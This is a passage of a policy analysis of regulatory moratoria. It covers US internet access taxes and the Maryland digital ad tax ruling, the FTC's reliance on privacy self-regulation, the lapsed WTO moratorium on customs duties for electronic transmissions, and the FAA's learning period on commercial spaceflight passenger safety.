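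The revenue that other states never collected is harder to estimate. Michael Mazerov, a policy analyst who wanted Congress to end the freeze, calculated in 2014 that it could be costing states and localities as much as $6.5 billion a year. He assumed that every state and locality would apply its sales tax to internet access, but some would not have. California passed its own moratorium two months before Congress did, and several states with the right to tax access gave it up. But 27 states taxed DSL as soon as they found a way, which suggests that many would have taxed all access if they could. The true loss in 2014 was therefore probably substantial but well below $6.5 billion.

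### Did the freeze help the internet grow?

Supporters in industry and government argued that untaxed access helped the internet spread. NTIA's *Networked Nation*, a report on broadband by a Commerce Department agency, praised President Bush for extending the freeze three times in recognition "that taxes constrain growth." Fewer than a fifth of American households were online when Congress was considering the act in 1998, and about half were six years later. The freeze may have contributed to this growth, but access also became faster over those years, and there was far more to do online.

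In 2004, Congress ordered GAO to study the effects of the freeze on state revenue and on broadband. The revenue study, published in January 2006, combined the Congressional Budget Office's work with case studies of eight states chosen for their variety. GAO warned that these states did not represent the others. Many of the figures were rough because companies did not report tax on internet access separately. GAO concluded that ending the old exemptions would cost states little, but that nobody could say how much the freeze as a whole had cost them without knowing which taxes they would otherwise have passed.

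GAO's broadband study, *Telecommunications* (2006), matched an early 2005 survey of 1,501 randomly chosen households with federal data on which companies offered broadband in each area. GAO also asked officials in 48 states and the District of Columbia whether they or their local governments taxed internet access. It used one statistical model to test whether companies were less likely to offer broadband where there was a tax. It used a second to test whether households that could buy broadband were less likely to do so where there was a tax, allowing for income, education, age and other characteristics.

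| Question | Households | Estimated effect of a tax | Probability of so large an estimate if there were no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did companies offer broadband? | 1,402 | Slightly less likely | 23 percent |
| Did households buy it? | 901 | Less likely | 7 percent |

The first result is too weak to distinguish from chance. It is also not strong evidence that taxes had no effect, because companies already offered broadband to 91 percent of the households, which left little variation to explain. The second result is statistically significant at the 10 percent level but not at the usual 5 percent level. GAO called it perhaps "weakly significant" and doubted the tax was the cause.

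There are good reasons for that doubt. The analysts recorded only whether a state had a tax, not how high it was, and they had no data on the price of broadband. Any other difference between taxing and nontaxing states could therefore show up as an effect of the tax. The estimate also seems too large. It implies that a tax lowered the share of households buying broadband by roughly six percentage points, from an average of 34 percent, so a price increase of around 6 percent would have put off about a sixth of all buyers. By comparison, high-income households were 39 points more likely to buy broadband than low-income ones, and households with a college graduate were 12 points more likely than those without.

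Evidence on why people stay offline also suggests a small effect. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2007), the think tank where Mazerov worked, argued that most households without a subscription had no computer, little interest or too little experience of the internet to see its value, so a bill 5 or 10 percent lower would not persuade them to subscribe. The group opposed the freeze, but later survey data support its argument. According to the Congressional Research Service, 24 percent of adults earning less than $30,000 did not use the internet in 2013, but only about 6 percent of people offline gave the cost of access as the reason.

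The Congressional Research Service still thought that the freeze had probably brought some people online, which also benefited existing users by giving them more people to reach. But most of the savings went to customers who would have stayed online even with the tax. If a tax rule did speed up online commerce in those years, *Quill*, which Congress did not design for that purpose, is the more likely cause, because it usually let online shoppers avoid the whole sales tax on their purchases.

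### The fight over digital advertising

The ban on access taxes is now mostly settled, and the act's ban on discriminatory taxes has become more important. In 2021 Maryland passed the first state tax on digital advertising. According to AP (2026), it applied to companies with at least $100 million in worldwide revenue, at rates from 2.5 percent up to 10 percent for the largest, and the state expected it to raise about $250 million a year for schools. Maryland had no statewide tax on billboards, newspaper advertisements or broadcast commercials.

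On August 14, 2026, the Maryland Tax Court ruled for Apple, Google and Peacock TV in *Apple Inc. v. Comptroller of Maryland* and ordered the state to refund the tax they had paid. The ruling depends largely on the word "similar." A tax on electronic commerce is discriminatory if the state does not generally tax similar services sold in other ways, but Congress never defined "similar." The court held hearings on the question of similarity alone.

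The state argued that digital advertising is a new business. Software sells each advertisement in milliseconds and chooses who sees it based on location, browsing and past purchases, which a billboard cannot do. The state's expert witness defined similarity so narrowly that he would not agree that a horse was similar to a race car. The companies answered that advertisers have the same aims and audiences in any medium.

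The court sided with the companies. It reasoned that all advertising tries to persuade people to buy or do something and that this shared purpose matters more than differences in how companies deliver it. It conceded that the issue might be "a close question in the abstract" and that the answer could change as technology develops.

Courts had ruled both ways in earlier cases. An Illinois court let Chicago extend its amusement tax to streaming services because the city already taxed comparable entertainment. An Arizona court allowed a tax on payroll software even though the state did not tax payroll work done by hand, reasoning that automation, not the internet, had changed the service. But in 2013 the Illinois Supreme Court struck down a rule that imposed tax duties on retailers whose online advertisements carried codes for tracking sales. Similar codes in print and broadcast advertisements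 did not trigger those duties. The Maryland court found the 2013 case the closest to its own.

The ruling may be overturned. The Maryland Tax Court is an administrative agency rather than a full court, and the state appealed in September, according to MediaPost's *Maryland Seeks To Reinstate Digital Ad Tax* (2026). But the court also found that the tax violated the Constitution's commerce and due process clauses, so Maryland would have to win on all of these grounds to keep the tax. TaxProf Blog's *Maryland Digital Ad Tax Rulings Shift Debate to What Comes Next* (2026) reports that Utah, Washington and Illinois have passed similar taxes in the past year. The Maryland decision does not bind those states, though companies are already challenging the taxes in Utah and Washington.

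Google was a few weeks old when Congress passed the act, and nobody was writing rules for an online advertising industry of today's size. The freeze was meant to give lawmakers three years to study a young industry, but it now helps some of the world's largest companies challenge state taxes aimed at them. States can still tax digital advertising under the act if they tax other advertising the same way, which would mean taxing the local newspapers and broadcasters that Maryland chose to exempt.

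## Early electronic commerce: privacy left to industry, and no customs duties

The tax freeze of 1998 was part of a wider policy of leaving online business alone, which the Clinton administration had set out a year earlier. Two more freezes came from the same policy: an informal decision to let companies regulate their own handling of customers' personal information, and a formal promise by WTO members not to charge customs duties on downloads.

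### The 1997 Framework

On July 1, 1997, the White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, the work of eighteen federal agencies under Ira Magaziner, an adviser to President Clinton. Its main principle was that the private sector should lead. Under the framework, governments were to encourage industry to regulate itself, avoid new taxes and tariffs on online business, and keep the law simple and predictable where they had to act. According to *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997), a law firm's newsletter, Magaziner described this as a commitment by government not to act.

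The administration argued that online business was changing so fast that rules would probably be out of date before governments finished passing them. Its second argument followed the same reasoning as Collingridge's, but applied it to governments instead of companies. It wanted to stop other countries from taxing and licensing the internet before the practice became established, and it wanted WTO members to agree on tariffs quickly, "before vested interests form to protect those tariffs."

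The restraint applied to privacy but not to copyright. In the *Memorandum on Electronic Commerce* (1997), which he issued the same day, Clinton told the Commerce Department to seek ratification of two new copyright treaties within twelve months. The treaties would give companies that sold films and software online enforceable rights. Over the same twelve months, officials were to encourage industry and privacy groups to adopt voluntary codes of conduct for customers' personal information.

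The privacy policy had no end date, but the administration said it would "reevaluate this policy" if industry could not provide effective protection. It did not define effective protection or say who would assess it. The policy also bound nobody outside the administration. Congress and the states could still pass privacy laws, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an independent agency that protects consumers, could recommend one. In practice the FTC assessed industry's efforts, mainly by counting privacy notices on websites.

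### Counting privacy notices

The FTC measured websites against four principles that government reports had developed since 1973:

- **Notice:** the site tells visitors what it collects and how it uses the information.
- **Choice:** visitors can refuse uses that go beyond the purchase they are making.
- **Access:** visitors can see the information about them and correct it.
- **Security:** the site takes reasonable steps to protect the information.

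An online bookstore that followed all four would explain why it wanted a customer's address, ask before selling it to a mailing list, let the customer correct it, and keep it safe from thieves.

In 1998 the FTC surveyed more than 1,400 commercial sites. In its main random sample, 92 percent collected personal information, but only 14 percent disclosed anything about what they did with it. The commission nevertheless gave industry more time. In 1999 it relied on two industry-funded surveys, one of them a study of 361 sites by Mary Culnan of Georgetown University. In early 2000 FTC staff again did their own survey, examining 335 sites chosen at random from those with at least 39,000 visitors a month, and 91 of the 100 busiest.

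| What sites posted | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample: any statement about privacy | 14% | 66% | 88% |
| Random sample: a full privacy policy | 2% | 44% | 62% |
| Random sample: something on all four principles | – | 10% | 20% |
| Busiest sites: any statement about privacy | 71% | 93% | 100% |
| Busiest sites: something on all four principles | – | 22% | 42% |

The jump from 14 to 66 percent overstates the improvement. The 1998 sample came from a business registry that included sites of every size, while Culnan drew from a list of the busiest servers, and busy sites were more likely to post something. The FTC conceded in its testimony to Congress, *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online* (1999), that the two figures were not directly comparable, but it charted them side by side in *Privacy Online* (2000).

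For the top line of the table, FTC staff counted any statement at all, even a single line assuring customers that an order form was secure. When they read the statements for content, only 41 percent of the randomly chosen sites that collected identifying information met basic standards of notice and choice. They did not check what sites did with the information, so the figures don't show whether companies kept the promises they posted or protected customers without saying so.

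Industry relied mainly on privacy seals for enforcement. These were logos that private organizations licensed to sites that followed their rules and accepted monitoring. TRUSTe, the first seal program, grew from about 500 sites to more than 1,200 in a year. But in 2000 only 8 percent of the random sample displayed any seal, compared with 45 percent of the busiest sites.

### The exception for children

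The 1997 Framework treated children as a special case because they may not understand what personal information they are giving away, and it warned that government might have to act if industry did not. In June 1998 the FTC asked Congress for a law to protect children's privacy online. Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act that October, the same month as the internet tax freeze.

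The act covers sites aimed at children under 13 and sites that knowingly collect personal information from them. These sites must tell parents what they collect and get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting it. Parents may review the information and stop its further use. A site may not make a child give more information than it reasonably needs to let the child play a game or enter a contest.

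In 2001 the FTC brought its first four penalty cases under the act, and two of the companies paid $35,000 each. The penalties were small, but the FTC could now act against a site for collecting children's information without parental consent. It had no such power to protect adults. It could sue a company for deceiving customers about privacy, as it did in 1998 when it accused GeoCities of misstating why it collected personal details. But it could not require a company to have a privacy policy, so a company could avoid such a charge by making no promises about privacy.

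### The vote of 2000 and the reversal

In May 2000 the FTC decided by three votes to two that industry's efforts were not enough. It asked Congress to require all consumer-oriented commercial sites to follow the four principles and to have an agency write the detailed rules. Contrary to the Framework's economic argument, it claimed that a privacy law would help online business grow. Polls showed that 92 percent of consumers worried about online misuse of their information, and one study estimated that such worries had cost online stores as much as $2.8 billion in sales in 1999. That would be roughly a tenth of that year's online retail sales, estimates of which ranged from $20 billion to $33 billion.

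The two dissenters disagreed about legislation. Swindle, in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle*, called the report "embarrassingly flawed" and objected to abandoning self-regulation. Thomas Leary, who dissented only in part, warned in *The Federal Trade Commission's May 2000 Report To Congress on Online Privacy* (2000) that a growing number of inconsistent privacy claims could confuse consumers, and he saw a case for a disclosure law. Four of the five commissioners therefore supported some kind of legislation.

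Congress had not passed such a law when the FTC changed its mind. Timothy Muris, who became chairman in June 2001, announced the reversal that October. Muris (2001), in *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference*, promised to raise the agency's spending on privacy by 50 percent and to enforce existing laws more strictly, but thought it too soon for a general online privacy law. He gave four main reasons:

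1. A 1999 law had required financial companies to send customers privacy notices, and the result was a flood of paper that few people could understand.
2. An FTC advisory committee of forty experts had not agreed on how to apply the principles.
3. Companies collected more personal information offline than online, so a law for the internet alone made little sense.
4. The internet's growth was slowing, and nobody had good figures on what a law would cost.

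The experience with financial notices was evidence that disclosure alone can fail. The other reasons were weaker grounds for having no law at all. The advisory committee had disagreed mainly about access and largely agreed on security, and the FTC had found notice and choice easier to put into practice, so the disagreement supported a narrower law. The extent of offline collection could equally have justified a broader law.

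Muris also praised industry by pointing out that only 2 percent of all sites had privacy notices in 1998, while virtually all of the most popular sites had them in 2000. This compares all sites with only the most popular. He gave the fairer figure for 2000, 62 percent, in a footnote.

CBS News' *A New Approach To Privacy* (2001) quoted Muris as wanting "at least" a pause while the FTC worked out how to enforce existing laws. The pause had no end date and, unlike the 1997 policy, did not depend on how well industry performed. Anthony replied the same day, in *Statement of Commissioner Sheila Anthony on the Commissions Privacy Agenda* (2001), that the private sector as a whole was still failing to regulate itself. She did not think Muris had made the case for abandoning the 2000 recommendation.

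### State laws and the results

Congress had preempted the states on internet taxes but not on privacy, so they could pass their own privacy laws. California passed the first state law requiring websites to post privacy policies, which took effect in July 2004. According to WilmerHale's *California Requires Online Privacy Policies, Prompting Changes to Websites*, it covered any commercial site that reached consumers in California, wherever the company was based. Almost any American site reaches California, so the law came close to setting a national rule. California was also the first state to make companies notify customers of data breaches, and all fifty states now have such laws (*California's Out Front*). In 2018 California passed a broader law that gives residents rights over the information companies hold about them.

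The early state laws mostly required companies to disclose their practices without restricting them. In 2013 California required sites to state how they respond to a browser's "Do Not Track" signal, but a site could comply by saying that it ignored the signal. Hunton's *California Amends Online Privacy Policy Law to Require Tracking Disclosures* (2013) notes that the change did not prohibit tracking people to target advertising.

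Foreign law also limited the American policy. The European Union prohibited transfers of personal data to countries whose protection it considered inadequate. American companies could still receive the data if they promised to follow a set of privacy principles agreed with the EU, known as Safe Harbor, and the FTC could sue those that broke the promise. An American company might owe its European customers protections that it did not owe its American ones.

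By most accounts, self-regulation did little for privacy. Hoofnagle (2005), in *Privacy Self Regulation*, called it a decade of disappointment and contrasted it with the FTC's national do-not-call list, which Muris had proposed in the same 2001 speech. Before that list, consumers who wanted telemarketers to stop calling had to rely on an industry-run scheme or ask each company separately. By 2005 people had put more than 80 million telephone numbers on the FTC's list. The comparison makes regulation look somewhat better than it should, because an unwanted call is easy to recognize and report, while someone whose data a company has sold may never know. But it does show that a federal rule was practical in a related field at the same time.

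The law professor Eric Goldman was less convinced. In *EPIC Report on Privacy Self-Regulation*, Goldman (2005) addressed the claim that online collection had become more pervasive and the public numb to it. He pressed privacy advocates to explain why consumers made so little effort to protect themselves. If consumers do not mind the collection, the failure matters less. But the FTC's polls from 2000 suggest that they did mind, since 57 percent of internet users said they had avoided using or buying from a site because they were unsure what it would do with their information.

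The history of the industry programs is stronger evidence, because it does not depend on what consumers wanted. Most of the programs appeared between 1997 and 2000, when a federal law looked possible. In *Many Failures*, Gellman and Dixon (2011) reviewed the main programs of 1997 to 2007 and judged their record poor. One was BBBOnLine, the seal program of the Better Business Bureau, a business-funded group that handles consumer complaints. It signed up several hundred companies in its early years but stopped taking applications in 2007, according to the World Privacy Forum (2011), the advocacy group that published the review. The Forum concluded that self-regulation fails once the pressure on industry ends. The timing fits that conclusion, though programs that few customers noticed might have faded anyway.

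The effect on firms is much harder to establish. Spending on internet advertising rose from $267 million in 1996 to $4.6 billion in 1999, but it was already growing before the Framework, and the policy covered the whole country, so there is no group of American firms outside it to compare. Some scholars doubted that the choice should be between regulation and self-regulation. *Law and Policy of Online Privacy* (2011) proposed "co-regulation," in which government and industry share the work of writing and enforcing standards.

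### A promise about downloads

Clinton's memorandum had also given the American trade representative twelve months to win agreement that nothing delivered over the internet would face a tariff. On May 20, 1998, six weeks before the deadline, WTO members agreed to "continue their current practice of not imposing customs duties on electronic transmissions." The memorandum had covered "all products and services delivered across the Internet," but the WTO members left their vaguer phrase, "electronic transmissions," undefined.

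Members made the promise in a non-binding declaration, outside the WTO's treaties on goods, services and intellectual property, so no member could bring a WTO case against another just for breaking it. They also set up a work program for the WTO's councils to examine how online trade fitted the existing rules and to settle questions such as whether a downloaded product is a good or a service. Members still had not answered that question when the promise expired 28 years later.

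Because the promise needed periodic renewal by consensus, a failed conference could end it by accident. *MC14 in Yaoundé*, a World Economic Forum article (Junio 2026), describes the 2026 expiry as the first since 1998, but Jose identifies two earlier lapses. The ministerial conferences in Seattle in 1999 and Cancún in 2003 broke down over other subjects before the promise could be renewed. Ministers extended it retroactively at Doha in 2001, and the WTO's General Council restored it in August 2004. Jose's account is more reliable because it explains how each lapse began and ended. Neither lapse came from opposition to the promise, and no member used one to charge duties, so it is understandable that many people remember the record as unbroken.

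Renewal became harder as trade moved online. In 1998 few products were traded digitally, so giving up duties on them cost governments almost nothing. By 2022 several developing countries thought it was costing them a lot. India, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Sri Lanka threatened to block renewal at that year's conference in Geneva and gave way only in its last days. In return, members added the first sunset clause, which would end the promise by March 31, 2024, unless they extended it. In 2024 they renewed it until the next conference or March 31, 2026, whichever came first, and left out any mention of a further extension.

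### What counts as a transmission

If a country charged a 10 percent duty on imported films, it would collect $1 on a $10 film imported on disc. Whether it could collect the same $1 when a resident downloaded the film from abroad depended on which of three interpretations of the 1998 promise one accepted.

| Interpretation | What had to stay duty-free | Duty on the $10 film |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Only the signal that carries the film | Allowed |
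| Intermediate | Products once sold in physical form, such as films, music, books and software | Not allowed |
| Broad | Everything sent electronically, including services | Not allowed |

India, Indonesia and South Africa favored the narrow interpretation. Critics replied that it made the promise nearly meaningless, because a signal has no value apart from its content and nobody wants to tax the signal alone. Indonesia is the only member known to have created a customs category for downloaded software and other digital goods. It did so in 2018 and set the duty at zero.

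The United States, Japan, Britain and others supported the broad interpretation. It worried some developing countries for another reason, because they feared that a promise covering services could later be treated as a commitment to open markets they had deliberately kept closed. Under the WTO's agreement on services, each member lists the markets it will open to foreign suppliers, and many developing countries had listed few online services. The European Union argued separately that a transmission can be a service and that customs duties do not apply to services.

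### How much money was at stake

A 2019 study by Rashmi Banga for UNCTAD, the United Nations trade body, gave the best-known high estimate of the potential lost revenue, about $10 billion a year for developing countries. OECD economists and several others, using different assumptions, concluded that the revenue would probably be modest and that the duties would harm the economy by more than the revenue they raised.

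Part of the gap comes from the tariff rate. Banga's figure assumes that countries would charge the highest duties WTO rules allow them, which for many developing countries are well above the duties they actually charge. For a country with a ceiling of 30 percent and an actual rate of 10 percent, this assumption triples the estimated loss.

Revenue estimates depend as much on which products are counted. Jose explains that governments used to collect only a small part of the disputed revenue, for instance on printed books that readers now download. Most of it is money they might collect from services they never taxed at the border. Cambodia's digital imports rose from $333 million in 2017 to $568 million in 2023, according to the World Trade Institute's *WTO Moratorium for Tariffs on Electronic Transmissions from Nostalgia to Pragmatism* (2026). A 10 percent duty on all the 2023 imports would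 raise about $57 million a year. If only a fifth of those imports were films, software and similar goods, a duty on those alone would raise about $11 million.

Both sums assume that Cambodians would buy just as much at higher prices, that every foreign seller would pay and that collection would cost nothing. The studies that find little benefit relax such assumptions. They count the higher prices for consumers and businesses, the tax revenue lost if businesses that rely on foreign software became less competitive, and the cost of working out what a download is worth and where it came from.

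Opponents of the duties add that a government can tax downloads without customs officers. Cambodia has charged a 10 percent value-added tax (VAT) on foreign digital services since 2021, and Facebook, Google and Microsoft have registered to pay it. But a VAT does not fully replace a duty, because it applies to domestic and foreign sellers alike. Some developing countries want a duty because it would give their own software and media companies an advantage while they grow. Many also have weak tax systems and would find duties easier to manage, though this argument is less persuasive for products that never pass through a port.

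### The Yaoundé conference

WTO ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, from March 26 to 30, 2026. The United States and its co-sponsors had proposed making the promise permanent, with a definition that covered both the signal and its content. Brazil, and separately a group of African, Caribbean and Pacific countries, proposed extending it only to the next conference, as members had always done, and leaving out a definition.

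The two sides moved closer during the meeting. India and South Africa stopped insisting that the promise expire. The United States offered to accept an extension to the end of 2030, with a review after four years, because businesses wanted predictability. Brazil and Turkey insisted on a two-year extension. By the end, none of the main parties to the dispute wanted the promise to lapse immediately, and the extensions they proposed differed by less than three years.

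USTR, the American trade office, blamed Brazil and Turkey for the lapse, but the United States could also have prevented it by accepting a two-year extension. It had less reason to compromise than most members, because dozens of countries, including nearly all its major trading partners, had already committed not to charge duties on American transmissions. Brazil had reasons to prefer a short extension, because each renewal gave members unhappy with other parts of the WTO's agenda something to bargain with.

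The conference closed without an agreement early on March 30. The promise expired that day, because under the 2024 decision it ended with the conference or on March 31, whichever came first. The World Trade Institute, however, dates the lapse to March 31.

### Since the lapse

Two smaller groups have tried to replace the promise. On March 28, while the conference was still meeting, 66 members with about 70 percent of world trade agreed to put a separate E-Commerce Agreement into force among themselves, according to DFAT (2026), Australia's foreign ministry, though Jose counts 67. Reuters' *WTO members bypass opposition to introduce world's first baseline digital trade rules* (2026) reported that other members had twice blocked efforts to add the agreement to the WTO rulebook. The agreement permanently bans customs duties among its parties, and the ban covers content as well as signals. It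 needs 45 ratifications, and in June its supporters were aiming to bring it into force by mid-2027, according to the WTO's *Members discuss preparations to bring E-Commerce Agreement into force by mid-2027*.

The other group, a coalition that had grown to 23 members, including the United States, Japan and Britain, moved faster. Since May 8, 2026, its members have promised not to charge one another such duties. The promise needs no ratification, but it lacks the general exceptions found in many trade agreements, which can let a government justify a measure that would otherwise break the rules.

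Turkey told the General Council in Geneva in May that it would no longer block a temporary extension. That removed one of the two objections, but the council took no decision, and members were still looking for a compromise in July.

Governments have not rushed to impose customs duties on downloads since then. Many countries' customs laws allow duties only on physical imports, so governments would first have to rewrite them. Most Southeast Asian governments already tax digital services in other ways, at rates of 7 to 12 percent in Indonesia, the Philippines, Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The African Continental Free Trade Area's protocol on digital trade offers one model for countries that do want duties. It exempts digital products that originate in a member country, which leaves members free to charge duties on products from elsewhere once they have determined where a download comes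 from.

Several of the nine trading partners that signed recent tariff agreements with the United States permanently committed not to charge duties on electronic transmissions, under the threat of higher American tariffs on their ordinary exports. Indonesia agreed to abolish its customs category for digital goods. Cambodia promised in 2025 to charge no duties and to support a permanent moratorium at the WTO "immediately and unconditionally."

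## Commercial spaceflight: a ban on passenger safety rules

The freezes on internet taxes, privacy rules and customs duties put money and personal information at stake, but the one Congress imposed in 2004 affects physical safety. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses private rocket launches and reentries and may set rules to protect people on the ground, but with narrow exceptions it may not do so for the people on board. Supporters call this freeze the "learning period," and some now cite it as a model for AI law. It was supposed to last eight years, but after at least seven extensions it ends on January 1, 2028.

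### What the FAA may require

In 2004 SpaceShipOne became the first privately built spacecraft to carry a person into space. Later that year Congress passed the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act, which gave the FAA authority over the safety of people aboard commercial spacecraft but suspended most of that authority.

The FAA does have rules for flights that carry people. According to GAO's *Commercial Space Transportation* (2024), companies must train their crews, control the cabin air, be able to detect smoke and put out a fire, and test the vehicle in flight before it carries passengers. These rules help everyone on board, but their legal purpose is to protect the public, because a pilot who passes out could crash into a town. Because the rules exist to protect the public, the FAA decided that those on crew qualifications and training did not apply to Blue Origin's New Shepard, a capsule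 that takes up to six people on an eleven-minute trip. New Shepard flies itself, and nobody on board can affect its path.

The FAA does not certify spacecraft as safe, as it does airliners, so passengers fly on informed consent. The company must tell them in writing that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe for carrying people, that they could die or be seriously injured, and that some hazards are unknown. It must also give them the safety records of its own vehicle and of all others that have carried people. Passengers can ask questions before signing their consent. They also waive most legal claims arising from the flight, so they would have little chance to sue if injured.

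NASA astronauts get more protection when they fly on private spacecraft because NASA writes its own safety standards into its contracts. It requires a design with an estimated chance of losing the crew no higher than 1 in 270. SpaceX, which flies NASA's astronauts, has generally used the same standards to satisfy the FAA on its private flights. A company that flies only tourists has no customer with the bargaining power to demand such standards.

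The FAA's authority covers only launch and reentry. No agency regulates the safety of private passengers in orbit, and ending the freeze would not change that.

### The exception and the 2014 accident

Congress left the FAA a way to act once something has gone wrong. The agency may restrict or prohibit a design feature or operating practice in two situations:

- it has caused a death or serious injury to someone on board;
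- it contributed to an unplanned event, during a licensed or permitted flight, that posed a high risk of death or serious injury.

The FAA may choose not to issue a rule, but if it does issue one, it must describe the incident that justifies it. If a faulty seat latch injured a passenger, for example, the agency could ban that kind of latch, but it would have no general power to set standards for seats, cabins or escape systems before anyone was in danger.

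Only one accident has met the test for the exception, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025). On October 31, 2014, Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up over California during a test flight, killing one pilot and injuring the other. The FAA issued no new rules in response. The National Transportation Safety Board, which led the investigation, did not recommend any, so the FAA's inaction was not obviously a failure. More than twenty years after Congress wrote the exception, the FAA had never issued a rule under it.

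### From 2012 to 2028

| Law passed | Freeze ran to | Kind of law |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 2012 | Commercial space law |
| 2012 | October 1, 2015 | FAA reauthorization |
| 2015 | October 1, 2023 | Commercial space law |
| Autumn 2023 | January 1, 2024 | Stopgap spending law |
| December 2023 | March 9, 2024 | Short FAA extension |
| March 2024 | May 11, 2024 | Short FAA extension |
| May 2024 | January 1, 2025 | FAA reauthorization |
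| December 2024 | January 1, 2028 | Annual defense law |

The main reason for the freeze hardly changed in twenty years. In 2004 Congress wanted a new industry to develop with fewer regulatory burdens, and in 2024 supporters still called the industry new. The 2015 law extended the freeze by eight years, the same length as the original term, but also ordered the FAA to prepare for its end.

The short extensions of 2023 and 2024 had more to do with Congress being late to renew the FAA's own legal authority, because the freeze was extended along with it. The National Space Society, which promotes space exploration, welcomed the May 2024 extension because it gave Congress more time to pass a new commercial space law with a longer limit on "premature and uninformed regulation." The bill containing this extension passed the House by 387 to 26 and the Senate by 88 to 4, according to SpaceNews (2024).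 It dealt mostly with aviation, so the votes are weak evidence of what members thought of spaceflight rules.

Congress did not pass the hoped-for space law in time, and in December it put a three-year extension of the ban into the defense law. Unlike the 2015 law, the extension required no further reports, and the ban continued after the work it was meant to allow time for had ended.

### The work meant to fill the time

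In 2015 Congress wanted companies to agree on voluntary safety standards and the FAA to report on their progress every thirty months. It also ordered reports on how to tell when the companies and the agency were ready for regulation.

| Report | Due | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Measures of readiness | August 2016 | October 2017 |
| Plan for a new safety framework | March 2018 | February 2019 |
| Independent assessment | December 2022 | April 2023 |
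| Updated plan | March 2022 | September 2023 |

The FAA completed the required paperwork, though late. Its first report listed signs of readiness, including the number of companies, insurers' willingness to cover flights and the extent of data sharing. The FAA set no targets for these signs because it wanted to leave Congress "maximum flexibility." The list also included the status of the learning period itself, which was circular because the end of the freeze would count as evidence for ending it.

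RAND, a research organization that the FAA hired to do the independent assessment, concluded that these signs could not support a scientifically valid judgment of readiness. Readiness was a condition for ending the moratorium that nobody could measure, like the "broad societal consensus" that scientists wanted before anyone edited an embryo.

RAND found in 2023 that significant work remained on the safety standards, and the FAA called them "not as advanced as expected." The agency's industry advisers had described companies' use of published standards as "minimal," and RAND found that nobody had good figures on whether individual companies complied with them.

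Data sharing did no better, because companies feared that reports of mishaps would reveal trade secrets to competitors. Airlines that volunteer safety data to the government have specific legal protection against disclosure, but Congress never gave space companies the same protection. Doing so would have been a fairly simple way to help the industry learn without safety rules.

RAND did not find that the freeze had helped to produce standards or readiness. It recommended that Congress let the freeze expire and give the FAA enough money for its new duties, while work on the standards continued. In September 2023 the FAA told Congress that it believed the industry and the agency were both ready "to develop and transition to a new safety framework." It also suggested that the lack of regulations might partly explain why there were so few standards, since companies have less need to agree on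 how to meet requirements when there are none.

### Fifty-one flights

Companies had made 51 crewed flights under FAA licenses or permits by May 2025, but only 15 of them took place between 2004 and the end of 2020. GAO counted no crewed launches or reentries from 2015 through 2017, so nobody flew in the first two years of the eight-year extension of 2015.

Thirty-six of the 51 flights were suborbital, meaning they reached space and came down without circling the Earth. One of these, the 2014 test flight, ended in a death, which gives an accident rate of 2.8 percent. With so few flights, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 1,400 to 1 in 7. The other 15 flights went into orbit without a serious accident, but the true risk for orbital flights could plausibly be as high as 1 in 6.

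A spacecraft would need about 800 flights in a row without a fatal accident to show, from flight records alone, that it met NASA's standard of no more than one fatal accident in 270 flights. Companies together made about eight flights a year between 2021 and mid-2024, a pace at which 800 flights would take about a century. Those flights were also divided among very different spacecraft, so a safe record in one is weak evidence about the others. SpaceShipTwo dropped from a carrier aircraft and glided back to a runway, New Shepard's capsule goes straight up and returns by parachute, and SpaceX's Dragon can stay in orbit for months.

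Accidents were also too rare during the learning period to provide many lessons. Useful lessons had to come from ground tests, near misses and engineering data, and the public could benefit only if companies shared that information.

The low numbers also support the industry's case. Few people were exposed to the danger, so waiting did little harm, and an agency writing rules in 2012 would have had almost no commercial flights to study. But the FAA could draw on NASA's standards, decades of government spaceflight and, from 2014, its own recommended practices, which it updated in 2023. FAA's *Recommended Practices for HSF Occupant Safety* describes the 2014 document as a possible starting point for later rules.

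### The argument over another extension

Nearly everyone involved expects regulation eventually, but they disagree about when. The companies on the FAA's advisory committee, which included every American operator, unanimously supported the learning period in 2023. The committee thought the industry would not be ready for rules until flights were routine and frequent, "which could take decades."

SpaceX's William Gerstenmaier told a Senate subcommittee that year that premature rules risked "freezing the industry at an early stage" and could hold back technology that would make flights safer. This concern is serious when companies are still trying such different designs, and it applies most to rules that specify a technology. The FAA has said it would write performance-based rules, which set a result and let each company choose how to achieve it. For example, a rule that a cabin must keep its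 occupants conscious if it loses pressure could apply to both a spaceplane and a capsule.

Companies also argue that they already have a strong incentive to be careful, because a fatal accident could ruin them. No passenger had died on an American commercial spaceflight as of November 2026. That record is consistent with the argument, but 51 flights are too few to settle it. RAND accepted that the incentive was strong but thought it might not be enough for newcomers, who may lack expertise or find some precautions too expensive.

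The industry's most practical objection to passenger rules is that the FAA is short of staff. Gerstenmaier called the agency "overwhelmed" by its existing licensing work, and GAO reported that it had failed to attract enough suitable candidates for four of ten jobs related to human spaceflight. Diverting its experts to passenger rules could delay launches. But while the freeze bars the FAA from writing those rules, the agency will find it hard to justify hiring people to write them, so the shortage may last as long as the freeze.

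The opponents' strongest argument is that a disaster would force the FAA to write rules under pressure. If several tourists died, the FAA could use the exception, and Congress would probably demand quick action, perhaps before the agency or the companies were prepared. Letting the freeze expire during a quiet period would give the FAA time to consult companies and test its proposals. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026) presents this as one of the main considerations for Congress.

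### Since 2025

In April 2025 an FAA advisory committee on future rules, made up mainly of industry members along with subject experts, found no "urgent need for a new safety framework." It reasoned that the industry was still in an early phase of development. It also rejected the complaint that work on standards had been slow, saying that the pace matched the industry's "minimal growth." That explanation is reasonable, but it weakens the argument that a learning period gets standards written, because the freeze can do little to speed up standards if they only come with more flights.

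The committee asked for better signs of readiness and a permanent advisory body. Instead, its charter ended that month, and the FAA abolished its older industry advisory committee later in the year. As of November 2026, the FAA had no formal body for getting the industry's advice on passenger safety.

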